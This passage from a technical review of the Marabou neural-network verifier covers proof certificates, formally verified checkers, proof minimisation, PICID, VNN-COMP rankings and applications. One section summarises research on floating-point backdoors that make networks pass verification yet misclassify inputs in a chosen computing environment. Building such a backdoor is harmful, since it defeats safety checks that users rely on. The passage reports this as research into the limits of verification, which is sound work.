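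The active case also needs a proof that f2 is 0. Adding the first two equations gives b1 + b2 = 0, and b1 is at least 0, so b2 is at most 0. The step from b2 ≤ 0 to f2 ≤ 0 uses the ReLU, so a combination of the linear equations cannot justify it. The certificate stores this step as a lemma containing the vector (1, 1, 0, 0) for the bound on b2 and the name of the rule that turns that bound into one on f2. Without the lemma, f2 could be as high as 1 and the left side as low as −0.5, so there would be no contradiction.

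Marabou may tighten many thousands of bounds in one run, and storing a separate derivation for each would take too much memory. It therefore keeps only two vectors per variable, one for the current lower bound and one for the current upper bound. When it derives a new bound from older ones, it combines their vectors into one that justifies the new bound directly from the equations and the starting bounds of the current branch.

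A checker goes through the tree and confirms that each split covers both segments of a ReLU, that each lemma follows a permitted rule, and that each leaf's vector leads to a contradiction. It doesn't need to run simplex or choose splits. However, the tree can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. This is probably unavoidable in general, because a method that always produced short certificates would mean that NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

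Isac and colleagues tested certificates on 180 ACAS Xu queries, of which Marabou found 113 UNSAT. The checker rejected 77 of the more than 1.46 million leaves in the certificates for these 113 queries. The rejected leaves came from 16 queries, most of which had very few. The SMT solver cvc5, which uses exact arithmetic, then showed in less than 20 seconds each that all 77 cases were impossible, so Marabou's answers to those 16 queries were correct despite the errors in their certificates.

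Producing certificates increased the running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them was usually considerably faster than solving the queries. But some of Marabou's bound-tightening methods could not yet produce proofs, so the experiments ran with those methods switched off. The 5.7% probably doesn't include the resulting slowdown.

### A checker with a formally verified core

The 2022 checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could make rounding errors. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Imandra calculates with exact numbers and can prove theorems about the code it runs. This first version was about 150 times slower than the C++ checker on ACAS Xu certificates, although it finished every example in under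 40 minutes. The team had so far proved only some basic linear algebra facts about it.

A year later, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, proved that the check at each leaf is correct. Their checker gives multipliers to the bounds as well as to the equations. In the active case above, it adds up these four lines:

```
−y + f2 + x = 0
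y − 1.5 ≥ 0
−f2 ≥ 0
1 − x ≥ 0
```

All the variables cancel, and the left sides sum to −0.5. But zero plus three non-negative numbers cannot be negative, so the constraints contradict each other. The Imandra proof shows that whenever the checker finds such a negative sum, the linear constraints have no solution. Desmartin and colleagues also proved that the two cases of a ReLU split cover every solution, and that each of Marabou's eight lemma rules is valid. They left it to future work to combine these results into a proof that the whole checker accepts only correct certificates.

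This extra assurance makes checking much slower. On 90 UNSAT queries about a robot navigation network, the Imandra checker took about 106 seconds per certificate, over a hundred times as long as Marabou needed to solve a query and write the certificate. The C++ checker took about 0.05 seconds. Both checkers accepted every certificate. Desmartin and colleagues believe much of the difference between the checkers comes from data structures they chose to make the proofs easier, so a faster version may be possible.

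### Making certificates smaller

Marabou stores lemmas as it finds them, before it is clear whether the final proof will need them. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for removing the unnecessary ones during the search. Whenever Marabou closes a leaf, the method finds the lemmas used to derive the bounds in that leaf's contradiction, then the lemmas used to derive those, and so on. Once Marabou has finished a part of the tree, it can delete any lemma from that part that no leaf has used.

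A second step removes lemmas that the proof uses but doesn't need. In the active case above, the left side exceeds 0 by 0.5. The lemma lowers the limit on f2 from 1 to 0, which contributes 1 to the left side, so there would be no contradiction without it. If the lemma contributed only 0.3, the proof would still work without it. The method first tries removing the lemmas that contribute least. Another version starts with those that depend on the most other lemmas, since removing one may make many others unnecessary.

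Across six benchmarks, this second version reduced certificate size by 37 to 82% and checking time by about 30 to 88%. It made verification 7 to 20% slower on five benchmarks and slightly faster on the sixth.

Smaller certificates also let Marabou solve more queries, because the original method often ran out of memory. With 16 GB and five hours per query, the original method solved 123 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries and ran out of memory on the other 57. Removing only the unused lemmas raised the number solved to 151, with no memory failures. Adding the second step lowered that number to 148 or 140, depending on the version.

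Another way to get a smaller certificate is to verify a smaller network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a certificate in two parts. One part is an ordinary Marabou certificate for a simplified network, and the other proves that the result also holds for the original network. The tool CORA simplifies the network by merging neurons with similar ranges and replacing their contribution to the next layer with an interval.

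In an example from Elboher and colleagues, three neurons have the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11], and feed into the output with weights 1, 1 and −5. CORA removes all three and lets the output shift by any amount between −0.55 and −0.45. Every output of the original network is still possible, so an UNSAT answer for the smaller network also holds for the original. A checker can confirm this by recomputing the interval. Elboher and colleagues did not implement or test the method, so it isn't clear how much it would save.

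### Learning from proofs with PICID

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, revised in September 2026, also use certificates to speed up the search. PICID combines Marabou with the SAT solver CaDiCaL and gives each ReLU a true-or-false variable, which is true if the neuron is active. The search then works as follows:

1. PICID chooses a segment for some neuron, using a score that combines Marabou's splitting rule with a common rule from SAT solvers.
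2. Marabou adds the matching bounds, tightens others and tells CaDiCaL if this settles any more neurons.
3. If Marabou finds a contradiction, PICID traces the proof back to the choices it depends on. It gives CaDiCaL a clause that rules out this combination of choices.
4. CaDiCaL returns to an earlier point in the search and continues. If the clauses contradict each other, the answer is UNSAT.

The absolute-value network could be part of a larger one, in which PICID chooses a segment for another neuron g before making f1 active. Marabou would again find a contradiction. If none of the bounds in the proof come from the choice for g, the clause is "f1 is not active", and PICID doesn't have to refute the same case again when it tries the other segment of g. PICID traces the proof with the minimisation method described above, so a proof with fewer lemmas can also give a shorter clause.

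PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. Each step in an Alethe proof gives the rule it applies and the earlier steps it depends on, and the last step derives a contradiction. For the absolute-value network, one part of the proof would show that f1 is not active, another would show that f1 is active, and the last step would combine the two. PICID translates Marabou's Farkas vectors and CaDiCaL's logical steps into this format. If a Farkas vector fails a quick test, PICID leaves a hole, which marks a step as unproved.

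With a standard format, users don't have to rely on a checker written by Marabou's developers. Isac and colleagues used Carcara, an independent checker that uses exact arithmetic and has far less code than PICID. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but other tools can translate Alethe proofs for the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL.

They compared PICID with a version of Marabou that writes Alethe proofs but does not learn clauses. The limit was 90 minutes per query for ACAS Xu and MNIST, and 30 minutes for SafeNLP and CERSYVE, a set of networks that certify the safety of control systems. The last four columns describe PICID's proofs:

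| Benchmark | Queries | UNSAT, Marabou | UNSAT, PICID | Valid | With holes | Invalid | No proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 82 | 95 | 94 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CERSYVE | 20 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| SafeNLP | 1,080 | 202 | 246 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| MNIST | 540 | 165 | 209 | 201 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 1,820 | 456 | 558 | 500 | 2 | 2 | 54 |

On UNSAT queries that every method solved, PICID was 2.3 to 5 times faster on average. On SAT queries, it found more counterexamples than Marabou on SafeNLP (620 against 578) but fewer on MNIST (25 against 36). Running PICID in parallel on 16 cores, with the split-and-conquer method, raised the number of UNSAT answers to 598 but made the proofs slower to check. On ACAS Xu, the average checking time rose from 503 to 1,014 seconds, and Carcara ran out of time or memory on 11 proofs. The parallel workers don't share learned information,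 so their proofs may repeat the same steps.

Isac and colleagues report that over 99% of the proofs were valid. This figure excludes the 54 queries that preprocessing settled, for which PICID writes no proof. If we include them, about 90% of UNSAT answers came with a valid proof.

PICID wrongly answered UNSAT for one CERSYVE query that Marabou had found to be SAT, probably because of numerical instability. The proof contained holes, which would have warned a user who checked it and which narrow down where the error could be. Carcara rejected the proofs of two other CERSYVE answers, which only PICID had found UNSAT. A hole or an invalid step leaves an answer unproved but not necessarily wrong, as the 77 rejected leaves in 2022 illustrate.

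NeuralSAT, another verifier that produces proofs, is much faster. It solved all 180 ACAS Xu queries, 135 of them UNSAT, but only 58 of its proofs passed their check within the limits, compared with 94 for PICID. NeuralSAT's proofs contain less detail, so its checker has to do more computation, and it does so in floating-point arithmetic. Isac and colleagues compared the two only on ACAS Xu because they had technical difficulties producing NeuralSAT's proofs for the other benchmarks.

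PICID currently supports only ReLU networks. It also doesn't use symbolic bounds such as DeepPoly's, which are hard to turn into detailed proofs. On the absolute-value network, for instance, PICID would have to split to refute y ≥ 1.5. The speedups above are therefore measured against a slower version of Marabou than most people would use.

The proof also does not cover preprocessing. In the example, it assumes the limits f1 ≤ 1 and f2 ≤ 1, so a mistake in computing them would not be detected. PICID would not have caught the vision-transformer error either. The vision transformers contain functions other than ReLU, and the wrong answers came from queries that Marabou had passed to Gurobi.

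### The network that actually runs

Even a correct proof may not apply to the network in use. Marabou's queries describe a network that calculates with real numbers, but deployed networks almost always use floating-point arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that these are different mathematical objects, and that proving a property of one does not prove it of the other.

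The result of a floating-point calculation depends on its precision and the order of its steps. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision. A neuron that computes this sum gives a different output in each precision, and the rest of the network can use that output to change its behaviour. Szász and colleagues used this method to build networks with backdoors, which behave safely in exact arithmetic but misclassify most inputs in a particular computing environment. Every verifier in the experiments gave wrong results for these networks.

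The objection applies to Marabou however carefully it solves its queries, because they describe a network that computes with real numbers. Exact arithmetic in the checker doesn't help, since it only makes the proof about that network more reliable. The backdoors require an attacker who can design the network and knows something about where it will run. But Szász and colleagues also cite work in which changing the order of operations was enough to create adversarial inputs, so the problem isn't limited to backdoors.

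To close the gap, a verifier would have to account for the number format and every order in which the hardware might perform the operations. Szász and colleagues argue that this is significantly harder. They suggest fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, because its rounding errors have known limits that a verifier could include in the query.

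## Results in competitions and applications

### How VNN-COMP works

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. Developers propose benchmarks, which are sets of queries with time limits, and since 2021 the organisers have run all the tools themselves on Amazon's cloud. Since 2023, a correct answer has scored 10 points, a wrong one −150, and no answer 0. A SAT answer needs a valid counterexample, while an UNSAT answer counts as correct unless another tool finds one. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points and the others get points in proportion to their scores, so in 2024 a benchmark of 21 queries counted as much as one of 1,080. A tool gets nothing for a benchmark it doesn't enter.

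Each team chooses from several machines that cost roughly the same, about three dollars an hour (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*). The main choice is between a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and one with fewer processors and a GPU. Marabou has always run without a GPU.

### Marabou's record

Marabou was one of twelve entries in VNN-COMP 2021. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes it as a portfolio. After a DeepPoly analysis, some processors ran Gurobi on the whole query while the rest ran a new search procedure. In 2022, Marabou came seventh of eleven, behind three tools that also ran without a GPU. It entered only five of the twelve benchmarks, which limited its score.

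Marabou's best official result was second place among seven tools in 2023. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, report a score of 594.1 for Marabou and 930.9 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. Marabou solved 594 queries, compared with 721 for α,β-CROWN. It ranked highest among the tools that ran without a GPU.

However, these totals include the faulty vision-transformer answers. Marabou answered UNSAT to all 200 queries in that benchmark and received the full 100 points, while α,β-CROWN solved 79. Some of the 200 answers may be correct, but 13 proven errors would have been enough to cancel the points for the rest. Without this benchmark, Marabou would have solved 394 queries and scored 494.1, placing fourth, behind PyRAT (585.5) and NeuralSAT (547.0). PyRAT also ran without a GPU, so Marabou would lose that distinction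 too.

*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that Marabou came third of eight. After the organisers stopped penalising NeuralSAT for correct answers in the wrong format, NeuralSAT moved up to second and Marabou dropped to fourth. The report lists the same version of Marabou's code as in 2023, so the result may be weak evidence of how version 2.0 performs. The listing could be out of date, though. On one benchmark used in both years, Marabou solved 22 of 32 queries in 2023 and 30 in 2024, so something in its setup may have changed.

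Marabou also received 403 penalties in 2024, all but one of them on SafeNLP, where it scored 0. The penalties cover both wrong answers and missing or invalid counterexamples, and the competition report doesn't separate them. α,β-CROWN answered all 1,080 SafeNLP queries without a penalty, 421 of them as UNSAT. Marabou got credit for 300 UNSAT answers, and three queries brought it neither credit nor a penalty. So at least 118 of its penalties must be for answering SAT to queries that α,β-CROWN found to be UNSAT. These errors are less dangerous than a false UNSAT because they are easy to detect.

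*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools, and Marabou is not among them. An eighth team, which the paper doesn't name, withdrew during the evaluation. Marabou is also not among the thirteen tools ranked in July 2026 in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). α,β-CROWN won again that year, with 2,344.0 points. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6, although its developers had built it in two months, mostly by having an AI model write the code.

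### What GPUs explain

The top eight tools in 2026 all ran on machines with GPUs. GPUs suit bound propagation because it is mostly matrix multiplication and a verifier can process many branches of the search at once. Simplex is harder to speed up this way because each pivot depends on the one before.

The 2024 results suggest that hardware is only part of the explanation. PyRAT, which computes bounds on sets of possible values, ran on the same type of machine as Marabou that year:

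| Benchmark | Queries | Marabou UNSAT | Marabou SAT | PyRAT UNSAT | PyRAT SAT | α,β-CROWN UNSAT | α,β-CROWN SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 134 | 45 | 137 | 47 | 139 | 47 |
| Collins RUL | 62 | 30 | 32 | 30 | 28 | 30 | 32 |
| Metaroom | 100 | 46 | 7 | 91 | 6 | 91 | 7 |
| NN4Sys | 194 | 24 | 0 | 53 | 0 | 194 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 0 | 30 | 67 | 25 | 117 | 32 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0 | 43 | 48 | 31 | 131 | 43 |

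Marabou nearly matched the winner on ACAS Xu and Collins RUL (a set of aircraft maintenance networks) without using a GPU. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, whose image classifiers have millions of parameters, it found almost as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but proved no properties. PyRAT proved 115 properties on these two benchmarks without a GPU, so the lack of a GPU cannot fully explain why Marabou proved none. α,β-CROWN proved more than PyRAT, which could be due to its GPU, its algorithms or both.

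### What the rankings leave out

Teams choose which benchmarks to enter and may tune their tools for each one. They also vote on which benchmarks count towards the main ranking. The time limits are short, at about two minutes per ACAS Xu query in 2023 and 20 seconds per SafeNLP query. A user who can run a verifier overnight may care more about which queries it can eventually solve.

The scoring also gives no credit for proof certificates. SobolBox, a 2026 entry, samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports UNSAT if it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that these answers are unsound, yet the organisers counted 204 of them as correct. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs for UNSAT answers as a longer-term goal. Requiring proofs would favour the proof-producing versions of Marabou, although they are slower and support fewer kinds of network.

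The competition has also been limited to queries that its file formats can express. It takes networks as ONNX files, a common exchange format, and properties in VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB could not express general linear constraints, or properties that involve several networks or several runs of one network. Many of Marabou's applications need such constraints.

### Writing queries in Python

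Marabou accepts ONNX and VNN-LIB files, but users can also build queries in Python. They load a network, which gives them a variable for each input and output, and then add linear equations and inequalities over these variables. They can also add ReLU, maximum or "either-or" constraints, or load a second network and connect it to the first.

For example, suppose we want to know whether raising the input of the absolute-value network can lower its output by at least 0.5. We load two copies of the network, with inputs x and x′ and outputs y and y′, and require x ≤ x′ and y ≥ y′ + 0.5. Marabou can return x = −1 and x′ = 0, which give outputs of 1 and 0. Separate limits on x and x′ cannot express this question because it depends on how the two inputs compare.

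This advantage is shrinking. VNN-LIB 2.0, which the competition introduced in 2026, allows several networks and nonlinear operations, and PyRAT already supports queries with several networks.

### Loops in robot navigation

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2023) used Marabou to choose between controllers for a small wheeled robot. Each controller is a network with nine inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Seven inputs are distance readings from a laser scanner, and the other two give the direction and distance to the target. The network's output determines whether the robot goes forward, turns left or turns right.

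A controller can trap the robot in a loop, for instance by alternating left and right turns. The query for this loop uses two copies of the network, one for the robot's state before the left turn and one for its state afterwards. Each turn is 30 degrees, the same as the spacing between the scanner's readings, so a left turn moves each reading to the neighbouring position. Six of the second copy's readings therefore equal readings from the first, and the seventh can take any value in the scanner's range. The query requires the first copy to select left and the second to select right. If Marabou returns SAT, the loop is possible. The right turn returns the robot to its first state, and it repeats the two moves forever because the network's output depends only on the current inputs. Checking for a loop in which the robot keeps turning left through a full circle takes twelve copies, with 768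 ReLUs in total.

Marabou found robot controllers that could get stuck in loops and others that could steer into obstacles, and trials on a real robot confirmed that the controllers it flagged were flawed. This is a good use of a verifier, because a developer can discard a bad controller and keep another. Passing the check is less conclusive, because an UNSAT answer rules out only one pattern of moves, and checking longer patterns requires more copies of the network and a harder query. The model also assumes that the robot turns exactly as commanded and that obstacles stay still.

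### Fairness in a job scheduler

In *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022) verify Decima, a graph neural network (GNN) that decides which computing job a shared cluster should run next. A GNN takes a graph as input, and Decima's graph represents the stages of each job and the dependencies between them.

One property they study is strategy-proofness, which means that a user cannot get a job scheduled earlier by misstating what it needs. The query takes a particular set of jobs, lets one user's stated requirements vary, and checks whether that user's job can move ahead of the job Decima would otherwise have chosen. Decima's structure is difficult to express in ONNX, so they built the query through the Python interface.

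The property held for the large majority of the job profiles tested, but Marabou found counterexamples for others. Each query fixes the jobs and their dependencies, so an UNSAT answer proves the property only for that profile. The counterexamples are enough to show that Decima isn't strategy-proof in general.

### Explanations with a guarantee

*VeriX* (Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett, 2023) uses Marabou to find pixels that are guaranteed to be sufficient for an image classifier's decision. Many other methods highlight the pixels that supposedly led to a decision, but few give this guarantee. The method goes through an image one pixel at a time and keeps a growing set of pixels that are free to change within a chosen limit. For each new pixel, Marabou checks whether the decision could change if that pixel were free as well. The pixel joins the free set if the result is UNSAT and becomes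 part of the explanation if it is SAT.

The final explanation guarantees that the decision stays the same however the free pixels vary within the limit. It is also minimal, meaning that no pixel can be removed from it, because each one failed the test when fewer pixels were free and would fail again. Testing the pixels in a different order could still give a smaller explanation, so VeriX starts with those that seem to affect the decision least, which tends to free more pixels.

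In *Towards Formal XAI*, Bassan and Katz (2023) also calculate how much larger an explanation could be than the smallest possible one. If changing a single pixel can change the decision, every valid explanation must include that pixel. If changing two pixels together can change it, every valid explanation must include at least one of them. Counting these cases gives a lower limit on the size of any explanation. They also group neighbouring pixels into bundles, which reduces the number of queries and makes the result easier to read.

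Both methods need about one query for every pixel or bundle in an image, so they are only practical for small networks. If Marabou times out, the safe choice is to keep the pixel, which makes the explanation larger than necessary. The explanations can also be too large to help a person much, like the sets of more than 800 pixels in the traffic-sign experiment by Elsaleh and colleagues.

### Realistic image changes

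Most robustness queries let each pixel vary independently, which rarely resembles how real images change. Marabou's developers contributed a VNN-COMP benchmark that tests more realistic changes by placing a second network in front of a digit classifier. Brix and colleagues describe this second network as a generative model that takes an image and a short code for a type of distortion, here shearing, and produces the distorted image. The verifier must determine whether the classifier can make a mistake when the code varies within a small region.

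The combined networks have between 342,000 and 855,000 parameters. Marabou solved 60 of the 72 queries in 2023 and 69 in 2024. However, an UNSAT answer covers only the images that the generative model can produce, so its usefulness depends on that model's accuracy.

### Aerospace and industry

Collins Aerospace contributed the Collins RUL benchmark to VNN-COMP. The benchmark's three convolutional networks, with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor readings over time. Some of the properties to be verified limit how much the estimate may change when 2 to 16 of the readings change by 5 to 40%. Others require the estimate to move in the right direction when a reading shifts, or to stay within a given range under certain conditions. Marabou solved all 62 queries in both 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it proved 35 properties and found counterexamples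 to 27. Most of these properties concern small regions around recorded inputs, so proving them doesn't show that the estimates are accurate in general.

Liu, Cofer and Osipychev (2023) studied a collision-avoidance network other than ACAS Xu in *Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou*. The network learned to plan flight paths around other aircraft through reinforcement learning. They checked whether its output could take two aircraft from a safe state to an unsafe one, where safety means keeping a minimum horizontal distance. Marabou needs linear constraints, so they first had to rewrite the geometry of the encounter in that form. They examined particular situations, such as head-on encounters and overtaking, and identified conditions in which the network could cause an unsafe transition. Checking single transitions can find dangerous states, but it doesn't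 show whether an aircraft would reach them in flight.

VeriFIRE is a joint project between industry and academia to verify an airborne wildfire detector that contains two neural networks (Amir, Freund and colleagues, 2022). The main property to verify is consistency, which means that if the system detects a fire, it should also detect the same fire at a higher intensity. This requirement is more useful than robustness to arbitrary noise, because an operator would care if the system failed to meet it. The paper describes work in progress, so it shows that industry is interested in Marabou's methods, but not that they have been used to certify a working detector.

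### Marabou inside larger systems

A network is usually only one part of a program, and it receives rescaled numbers, while users think in metres or degrees. Vehicle (Daggitt, Kokke et al., 2024) is a language for writing properties in the user's own terms. It translates a property into Marabou queries and can pass the verified result to Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The user can then prove something about the whole system, for example that a car with a neural controller stays on the road despite crosswinds. That proof still relies on Marabou's answer being correct.

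CAISAR (Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues, 2022), from the French research institute CEA List, gives users one specification language for several verifiers, so they can send the same property to Marabou, PyRAT or another tool without rewriting it. This makes it easier to compare the tools' answers and catch a false UNSAT.

Researchers also continue to build on Marabou. Isac published a tutorial on it in 2026, and new or revised papers on the lookahead, conflict-reuse and proof-based learning methods appeared that year. Davis and colleagues added lookahead to Marabou and α,β-CROWN, which they chose as representative branch-and-bound verifiers. Such verifiers split a query into cases and compute bounds for each. But much of this work consists of experimental extensions, which may not benefit users of the standard release until the developers merge them.
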